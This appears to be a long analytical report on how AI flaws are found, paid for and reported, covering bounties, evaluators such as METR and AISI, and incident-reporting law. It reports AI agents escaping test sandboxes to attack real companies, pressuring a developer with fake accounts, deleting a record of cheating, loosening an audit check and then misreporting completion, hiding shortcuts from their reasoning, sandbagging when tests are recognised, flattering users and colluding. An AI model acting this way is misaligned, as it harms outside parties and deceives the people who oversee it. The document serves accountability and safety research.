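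Exploit brokers buy vulnerabilities from finders and resell them, often to governments, usually without telling the company that could fix them. Some have published price lists for flaws in phones and browsers. It is unclear whether any broker publishes prices for AI flaws, and reliable prices for unlocked models on criminal markets are hard to find. There is no good public evidence of a regular secret market in AI flaws, though a well-hidden one might leave very little evidence.

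A market in jailbreaks would probably be small. Buyers have little reason to pay much more for a jailbreak than it costs to find one, and FAR.AI's testers broke two leading models for under $300 each. People also post jailbreaks on X for free. A jailbreak that worked on the best-protected models would be worth more, but it might not last long, because the developer can monitor the requests sent to its servers. Brokers would probably be more interested in a flaw like EchoLeak, which could have let an attacker steal business data without anyone clicking a link.

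### Legal duties to report incidents

The EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both require companies to report certain incidents to a public authority. Article 73 of the EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a similar duty to report to the EU's AI Office. Neither article requires the authorities to publish the reports. FLARE-AI doesn't produce reports in the form that regulators require, so a company would have to file those separately.

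SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of incident that count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
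- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

SB 53 also covers some dangerous deception by a model, but only outside an evaluation. A developer that receives a report of an unused jailbreak therefore normally has no duty under the law to tell the state about it, however dangerous it might be.

The public can submit reports too, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. The California Legislature exempted developers' incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information.

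California's AI law did not cover a major incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, when agents escaped the test environment. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. In August a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. There were no known deaths or injuries, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

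That result is hard to reconcile with how supporters presented the bill. A California State Senate press release listed major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of incidents companies would have to report. At the August hearing, legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether developers have had no reportable incidents or have failed to report the ones they had.

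In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly reported 27 incidents, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI says it was transparent with the attorney general and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The two totals may rest on different definitions, but if they are comparable, OpenAI publicly reported no more than a third of the cases.

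A developer that discloses more than the law requires may attract lawsuits and bad publicity, while a competitor that keeps quiet looks safer. KQED warned in July that other developers' silence didn't mean they had had no similar incidents. By early September, Meta had disclosed that its agents had also accessed outside systems without permission. Requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing them. This may be one reason OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

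New York and Illinois have developed similar frameworks. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Removing the exclusion for evaluations would help, but only if the law also covered break-ins that injure nobody. The reports would still be confidential unless the legislature also changed the confidentiality rule.

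## Who looks for deception, sabotage and other misaligned behaviour?

The developers' own staff do most of the searching for misaligned behaviour, along with a few non-profits and government institutes that developers give access to. Bounty hunters rarely look for it, because few bounties pay for it and outsiders usually can't see the evidence.

### What the work requires

Bounty hunters test released products, but developers often use a new model internally before releasing it. If that model sabotages the company's own research, no customer will see it, so a tester needs access to the unreleased model to catch it.

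The tester also needs to read the model's reasoning. Most leading models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a plan to cheat may appear there but not in the answer. Developers usually show customers only a summary of this reasoning. Training records also help the tester see when a behaviour appeared and what had changed just before. Finally, the tester needs long runs of the model and some way of reading them all.

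Looking for misaligned behaviour takes a lot of time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI agents, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of work for one person. METR was studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research rather than looking for deception, but a thorough study of deception could easily take as long. A bounty hunter who worked 40 hours a week for 28 weeks to earn $7,500, the top reward in OpenAI's safety bounty, would make less than $7 an hour, even if success were guaranteed.

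### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts free use of their models. In November, METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. A lack of money therefore probably limits it less than a lack of access and skilled staff.

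METR doesn't charge for its evaluations, so a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it can deny METR access to its next model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. Developers cooperated in 12, and the other three tested Chinese models that anyone can download.

Donors could bias METR in the opposite direction, because some give money specifically to reduce catastrophic risks and might reward alarming findings. METR's recent work doesn't fit that suspicion very well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but it also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

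Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. Developers have let it test models before release and have published its results in their own system cards, so they choose when the public sees them. The published results are sometimes unflattering. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic released a later version.

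That September, Apollo and OpenAI published joint tests of a training method meant to reduce covert rule-breaking. The rate in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The researchers warned that the model had also become more likely to recognise when it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose predecessor received £100 million in 2023. AISI relies on developers for access to unreleased models, but not for its budget. In August 2026 it published a result that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the company's cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately allowed. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment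 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the incident on the same day in October. They disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. The answer matters a great deal to customers, so a developer that controlled AISI's report would have been tempted to remove the disagreement.

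### Who can stop an evaluator from publishing?

METR's agreements with developers have changed quickly. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from its tests. Some arrangements from that period required METR to submit its evaluation reports for the company's approval. The table shows three agreements that covered work METR published in 2026.

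| Work | What METR could see | The company's control |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and other private information | No approval of the public report, but each company could remove its own information or withdraw silently |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction, neither of which Anthropic used |
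| Study of research speed at Anthropic, August–October | Internal data, and interviews with staff | Redaction of private information, which METR could disclose |

The second agreement was older than the third, although METR published both pieces of work that autumn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) expect new terms for later reviews.

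METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the four companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. The report is unusually frank about how METR's relationships with the companies influenced the work. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. If a company had withdrawn, the public might never have known.

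In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. OpenAI has also given one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, three weeks of deep access.

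Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders can examine that information and publish reasoned conclusions. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions and, because of this disclosure, know that they can't check most of the reasons behind them.

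*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why such redactions are a problem. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. An accountant can check a company's books against established standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test only because training taught it to pass. An evaluator's approval is therefore less reliable than an accountant's, and the public has more reason to want the evidence itself.

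In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few people and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

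METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that it can criticise a company despite these ties. However, Anthropic could easily tolerate that criticism, since METR agreed that the risk was low. A finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would be harder to tolerate, and Gyges is right that Anthropic could then end the arrangement. Only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would prevent that.

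Access also brings a duty of secrecy. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename (METR (2026)). This protects developers, but it could make it harder for METR's staff to notice that two companies' unreleased models share a flaw. The precautions are still reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one of them, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, though METR believes they saw nothing sensitive.

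### OpenAI's $500,000 challenge

In August 2025, OpenAI invited the public to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model it had just released that anyone can download and run on a good laptop (Infosecurity Magazine). It offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported flaws through Kaggle, a data science competition website, and named deception and reward hacking (gaming a test or a grader) among the things to look for. This is the closest thing so far to a market test for misaligned behaviour. The prize fund was about 67 times the top reward in OpenAI's later safety bounty.

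The challenge also removed several of the usual obstacles. Contestants could read the model's full reasoning, run it as many times as they could afford and attack it without risking having their accounts banned. They still had no records of how OpenAI had trained it, and they had only three weeks.

Over 5,900 people took part and more than 600 entries made the ranking, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the German research centre MCML. The prize money comes to about $85 per participant, almost the same as in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest. A team in the top ten could expect far more. If ten teams shared the fund equally, each would get $50,000, enough to pay for several months of work.

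Some of the entries are public:

- Holistic AI, which sells software for governing AI, finished in the top ten with tests of the model as part of a larger agent system. Holistic AI used its press release about the result to promote its product.
- The research centre's own team, which finished in the top 20, studied ways to get past safety guardrails that rely on the model's reasoning.
- Another team found a jailbreak based on forged reasoning. It was the favourite of ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a contestant's account of the closing workshop.
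- The same contestant received an honourable mention for showing that the model's behaviour was inconsistent when it appeared to recognise a test. The jury called this "particularly interesting work in evaluation-aware sandbagging", as ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, reports. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can.

Two of these four entries were about getting past safeguards, although the challenge had explicitly invited other kinds of flaw. The four aren't a fair sample, because three come from people publicising their own success and the fourth is one contestant's favourite. But the result is what one would expect if contestants rely on skills they already have, since even for $50,000, someone who has spent two years on jailbreaks won't become an expert on deception in three weeks.

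Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the competition rewarded vulnerabilities that nobody had previously identified. Each team could submit up to five findings, with reproducible experiments and a written account of its methods. A panel of experts then had about two weeks to judge the findings on qualities such as novelty, severity and reproducibility. If 600 teams had each submitted five findings, the panel would have had to assess nearly 200 a day.

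Novelty is also harder to define for misaligned behaviour than for a data leak. If one team catches a model underperforming on a chemistry test and another catches it underperforming on a coding test, the judges have to decide whether that is one flaw or two. A rule that rewards only new flaws also gives nobody a reason to measure how often a known flaw occurs. For deception, that frequency may be more useful to know than another new flaw. A developer already knows that its model sometimes deceives people, but it may not know whether the model does so once in a hundred tasks or once in a million.

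The challenge shows that a large prize can quickly attract hundreds of teams to a broad search for flaws, including misaligned behaviour. It can't show whether they would do as well on a leading commercial model, where they couldn't read the full reasoning and each test run would cost much more.

### Anthropic's search through its own records

*Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic checked its own hacking tests because OpenAI had announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. One model had uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 computers before it was removed. Anthropic published these cases on 30 July.

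Anthropic's first search missed an incident because the AI agents used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while collecting files to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

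Reviewing the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to use AI. But this meant a Claude model was checking other Claude models' work. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools against this.

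The public learned about the January incident on 9 September, about eight months later. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about it for most of that time, so most of the delay wasn't a decision to keep quiet. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, stresses that the models hadn't decided to break out. An outside partner had supplied the tests and connected them to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation.

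Anthropic had several reasons to publish. OpenAI had just admitted something worse, which would make Anthropic's cases look mild. Anthropic had also notified the affected organisations, any of which might have gone public, and it was about to give METR the transcripts. But publishing risked lawsuits and the loss of customers' trust, and California's law probably didn't require a report.

Anthropic's explanation became more self-critical. In July it emphasised a failure of containment, which put part of the blame on the test's setup. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

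Outside bounty hunters could not have found these incidents because the transcripts were private. OpenAI and METR prompted Anthropic to look without having to find the flaw themselves: Anthropic started its first search after an announcement by OpenAI, a competitor, and found the fourth case while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers often penalise a model for taking shortcuts to pass a test. In Google's case, the company accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning as well during one training run. A model can avoid that penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, but also by continuing to take them and not mentioning them in its reasoning.

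Google published the results on 13 October 2026 with its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

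The two changes compound. If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have hidden about 11. By the end it would have taken about 126 and hidden about 46, four times as many. This estimate is rough because the 26 percent increase is in features that tend to accompany shortcuts, not in confirmed shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation, though the runs were small.

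Google's researchers found the effect by analysing an existing run. The quoted passage doesn't date the run, so it doesn't show how long Google took to publish. An outsider couldn't have measured the change, because doing so requires the model's reasoning and solutions from both the beginning and end of training. Someone who tested only the final model would have seen reasoning with fewer suspicious words, and might have concluded that the model was more honest.

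Publishing the case probably did Google little harm. The run was small and wasn't part of any product, so customers had no reason to worry, and the researchers could present the mistake as a useful warning to other developers. The main risks were embarrassment and critics asking whether the same thing had happened to a commercial model. A company that found the effect in its best-selling model would face a much harder choice about whether to publish.

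### Tools that anyone can use

Outsiders can do some of this work without a developer's permission. AISI has offered Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models, since 2024. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an auditing tool built on Inspect. The user describes a situation in ordinary language, such as one in which the tested model works in an office and discovers that its employer is hiding something. A second AI model plays the people and software in that situation over many exchanges, and a third reads the transcript and scores the tested model's behaviour.

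Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 behaved best overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Some models also tried to report their employer to outsiders for supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

Anthropic built Petri, chose the situations and ranked its own model at or near the top, so a sceptic might discount the ranking. But Petri is free and its code is public, so a competitor or a student can repeat the test with other situations. They have to pay to use the model, which METR can do for free.

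Petri can't replace access, because it only tests how a model behaves in invented situations, and a capable model may notice that a situation isn't real. Users of a commercial model often can't read its full reasoning to check whether it noticed. A test with 111 starting situations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

New tests can reveal abilities in a model that people have used for months. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well a model can control its written reasoning. A model with this ability could keep a bad plan out of its reasoning. Cheng points out that nobody knew Gemini 3.1 Pro had the ability when Google released it, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

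## Does the market overlook the failures that matter most?

The market overlooks some of the failures that matter most. It covers some catastrophic risks, since two developers pay well for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. But it offers outsiders very little for finding models that deceive people, chatbots that make users dependent on them, or groups of agents that fail together. More money would help with some of these failures. For others, the main obstacle is a lack of access or of a way to measure the problem.

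### A claim that could be false

The claim is that the effort people put into finding each class of failure and the rewards they get for it don't follow the class's expected harm, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. The claim would be false if the classes with the most expected harm also received the most attention, whoever it came from.

A perfect match would be the wrong standard, though. An extra hour of searching helps only if it might find something new and the developer could then act on it:

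**harm prevented per extra hour = chance of a new finding × chance that it leads to a repair × harm avoided**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour spent looking for data leaks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a new one, that the developer repairs half of those found, and that each repair avoids $1 million of harm. The hour is worth $500 on average. Suppose also that an hour spent looking for ways a model could commit sabotage has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one, that the developer can repair only one in ten, and that each repair avoids $100 million of harm. That hour is worth $100 on average. The next hour would then be better spent on data leaks, even though sabotage is far more dangerous.

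Nobody has these numbers for real failures. But outsiders can check whether anyone pays people to find a given class of failure, and whether the people who found the known cases were being paid to look. If users and journalists keep finding failures of that class before paid testers do, the testers are probably being paid to look in the wrong places.

### Why people disagree about what matters most

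*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers mostly study injustice and harms that are already happening, while the safety papers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. A language model classified 95 percent of the papers as not seriously engaging with the other field, and the researchers checked part of its work.

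People who stress present harms point out that discrimination, false information and harm to vulnerable users already have victims, many of whom cannot appeal a machine's decision. Some of the ethics papers add that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from these victims, and that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that real systems often lack. The second argument has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face.

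People who stress catastrophic misuse or loss of control reply that some disasters can't be undone, so society can't wait to learn from the first one. A record without disasters is also little reassurance when each new model can do more than the last.

The disagreement is only partly about values. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI helps someone cause a pandemic that kills ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but if the chance is 1 in 10 million, it is one death a year. No available data can show which probability is closer to the truth, so two people who care equally about every death can rank the classes in opposite orders. The claim therefore has to be tested under both rankings.

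### Eight classes compared

The answers in this table are simplifications, and the last column covers only cases that became public.

| Class of failure | Is a reward offered? | Can outsiders test it? | Can one report prove it? | Can it be fixed singly? | Who found the known cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks and account takeovers | Yes, widely | Yes | Yes | Usually | Bounty hunters and security firms |
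| Prompt injection | Often, if it causes harm | Yes | Yes, if it works reliably | One route can be closed, but not the underlying weakness | Security firms, contestants and academics |
| Jailbreaks for biological weapons | Yes, at two developers | Yes, at some risk to their accounts | Yes | A filter can block it, but it may return | Approved testers, independent researchers and evaluators |
| False information | Rarely | Yes | Only a single error, not a pattern | Rarely | Users and journalists |
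| Discrimination | Rarely, mostly in short contests | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | Users and academics |
| Misaligned behaviour | Rarely, mostly in short contests | Partly | Sometimes | Rarely | Developers' staff and outside evaluators |
| Flattery and dependence | No known standing reward | Only in part | No | Rarely | Users and journalists, then developers |
| Failures between agents | No known standing reward | Mostly in simulations | Rarely | Sometimes | Researchers and security teams |

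The rewards are concentrated in the top three rows, where a single report can prove the flaw and the developer can do something specific about it. These rows include both everyday crimes and a possible catastrophe, so severity alone doesn't explain the pattern.

### Biological weapons, discrimination and false information

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to $50,000 and $35,000 respectively for biological jailbreaks, which counts against the simple claim that nobody pays for the most dangerous failures. No public disaster forced them to do this. Both companies could write down a clear test (a fixed set of forbidden questions) and retrain their filters on whatever got through. But these programmes protect only two developers' models. The market doesn't pay for biological jailbreaks of the models with the worst safeguards, and an attacker will choose the least protected model that is capable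 enough.

Much less money is offered for finding discrimination than for finding security flaws. A search reported in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five programmes that had paid outsiders to find bias, all of them short contests launched between 2021 and 2024. The four that published their prize money had offered about $77,000 in total, less than half of what OpenAI now offers for one exceptional security report. Piao and colleagues note that some companies also set bounty prices for bias in 2024, and that Skyscanner gives finders an example query for testing it.

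In the first of the five contests, the reward had little to do with the discovery. In 2020 many Twitter users complained that the site's automatic photo cropping was racially biased. Twitter studied the problem, partly withdrew the tool and then, in 2021, offered $7,000 to people who could find further harms in it, but gave nothing to the users who had complained. The scoring also gave more points for harms that affected more people. Critics pointed out that this discouraged people from looking for bias against small groups, such as transgender people.

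Academics do study discrimination, as the 1,775 ethics papers show, but a conference paper doesn't oblige a company to respond. For someone who ranks present harms first, the claim that the market overlooks the most important failures holds well for company rewards but poorly for research.

### Misaligned behaviour

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried paying outsiders directly. From August to September 2025, it offered prizes for clear examples of agents pursuing unintended goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards. The prizes ranged from $250 to $1,000 and totalled $3,750, or about $13 per submission.

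In one winning entry, an agent was asked to solve a puzzle without writing a program, but it wrote one anyway. When the puzzle's software detected this and created a file recording the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file. In another winning entry, an agent had to audit financial transactions, and a checking program reported that the agent had flagged too few. The agent loosened the definition of a suspicious transaction, edited the total in the report and passed the check. It later said it had completed the task and didn't mention the looser definition.

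Each entry included its own software environment, so the judges could rerun it. This weakens the argument that outsiders can't test or prove misaligned behaviour. But contestants could keep adjusting a scenario until an agent misbehaved, so the entries show that a behaviour is possible, not how often it happens in ordinary use. The judging criteria also included "viral potential" and how easily non-experts could grasp the threat, so a subtle failure in training would have done badly even if it was more dangerous.

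Research effort is less lopsided than the rewards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 standard tests of how safely agents behave. Five mainly covered prompt injection, four covered agents that break rules to reach a goal, and six covered loss of control, including sabotage and resistance to shutdown. Li and colleagues still conclude that the field concentrates too much on threats from outside the agent. The counts don't measure how thorough each test is, and only one of the six tests on loss of control had passed peer review by early 2026.

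Work on the well-paid classes may not help much with the others. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four of the tests, covering harmful requests, prompt injection and rule-breaking, they found no sign that the same models did well on all of them. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 1 would mean they were identical. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result gives no reason to expect that fixing prompt injection will also make agents honest.

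For someone who cares most about preventing catastrophes, leaving the search for misaligned behaviour mainly to salaried staff and a few evaluators may be a sensible division of labour, but few other people are in a position to notice if the staff miss something.

### Flattery and dependence

Some harms develop slowly and are visible only across many users. One example is flattery by chatbots, which researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot that calls one mediocre business plan brilliant does little damage, but if it agrees with everything millions of people tell it, some of them will make bad decisions, and a few may lose touch with reality.

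One of the first warnings about ChatGPT came from its users, who began emailing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders in March 2025 to say that the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the company's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

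The next month OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. In a trial, users liked the new version and were more likely to come back each day. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI ran no formal test for sycophancy before launch and gave more weight to the good trial results. It released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained of absurd flattery. The company went back to the March version, which Altman had also described as too sycophantic.

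OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and false statements were mainly used to track progress. OpenAI's internal checks therefore prioritised the same kinds of failure as its bounties. The company promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches.

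Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine went to hospital. We can't tell from these cases how many crises would have happened without the chatbot, but they revealed a problem that no bounty had covered.

A bounty hunter would have struggled to find problems in how ChatGPT responds to people with signs of psychosis or mania. These problems depend partly on who is using it, so a healthy tester could send thousands of messages without seeing one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly users, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Only OpenAI could calculate this, because only it could search everyone's conversations.

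Users can still spot flattery in their own chats. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, describes people comparing answers from different chatbots and checking whether a chatbot contradicts itself. These methods help people who already suspect flattery, but those at greatest risk are the least likely to suspect it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by two Anthropic employees and two outside researchers, examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude for related harms. It reports that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief that others were persecuting them. The researchers usually couldn't see what users did next, so the figure measures risk more than harm. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave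 a thumbs up more often than average when the conversation had a moderate or severe potential to mislead or disempower them.

This last finding explains why the market does badly here. Users will complain if their data leaks, but they may give flattery a good rating and return the next day. OpenAI's commercial incentives still favored flattery after the scandal. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and one of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

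### Failures between agents

Agents that behave acceptably alone can cause harm together. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Anthropic in which price-setting Claude agents colluded and agents with incompatible goals sabotaged one another. Agents built on the same model also tended to make the same choices, so many of them could make the same bad decision.

Researchers do study this class. Nine of the 40 tests that Li and colleagues examined mainly address groups of agents, more than address any other risk. In one of them, attacks on a coding agent succeeded 62.5 percent of the time when it worked alone and 83.7 percent of the time when a central agent directed a group. But all nine tests take place in closed simulations where the agents have only a few tools, and none tracks how an error spreads through a system that a company uses.

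It is hard to do better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that these failures often need time to develop, so asking each agent a list of questions generally won't reveal them. Testers have to assemble the whole group and let it run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that such failures often appear unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. When a group does fail, testers may not know whether the interaction between agents caused the failure. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on the security of agent groups, identifies only six evaluations that compare a group with a single agent or its equivalent.

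Outsiders can run realistic experiments if they build the setting themselves. In *Agents of Chaos*, a research paper with the same title as CrowdStrike's game, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks experimenting with agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own files. The paper describes eleven cases, including unsafe habits that spread from one agent to another and agents that said they had finished a task when they hadn't.

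The best-known case so far came from a developer's own test. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents made contact with each other through a shared store of software packages, and most of the agents active there joined in. Security teams noticed the attack. Five months earlier, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had described evidence of such failures in deployed systems as limited. Evidence from ordinary commercial use is still limited, since these agents were in a test.

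It is also unclear who would pay a finder. If one company's shopping agent and another's pricing agent together cheat a customer, each company can say its own agent followed the rules. A bounty normally covers only the sponsor's products, so a failure that occurs only when both agents interact may fall outside both companies' programmes.

### Does developers' own testing fill the gap?

Companies also look for flaws without bounties, and may work hard on a class of flaw that they never mention to outsiders. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was a far larger effort to find dangerous behaviour than any bounty has produced. If developers' staff do a good job of covering the classes that bounties don't pay for, the low rewards hardly matter.

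The GPT-4o update is the best evidence against relying on AI companies to prevent these failures themselves. OpenAI launched it despite having the data, the staff and a written policy against sycophancy, and even though some of its testers had noticed something was wrong. Staff are more likely to win an argument about a data leak, which damages the business, than one about a feature that brings customers back.

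One bad launch doesn't prove that internal testing usually fails, though. When staff catch a problem before release, the public often never hears about it, so a list of known cases makes internal testing look worse than it is. By October 2025, OpenAI had added emotional reliance to its standard tests, and it estimated that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory responses in that area by about 80 percent. It made these changes only after users, families and journalists had drawn wide attention to the problem.

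### Are the unpaid classes neglected or just unsuited to bounties?

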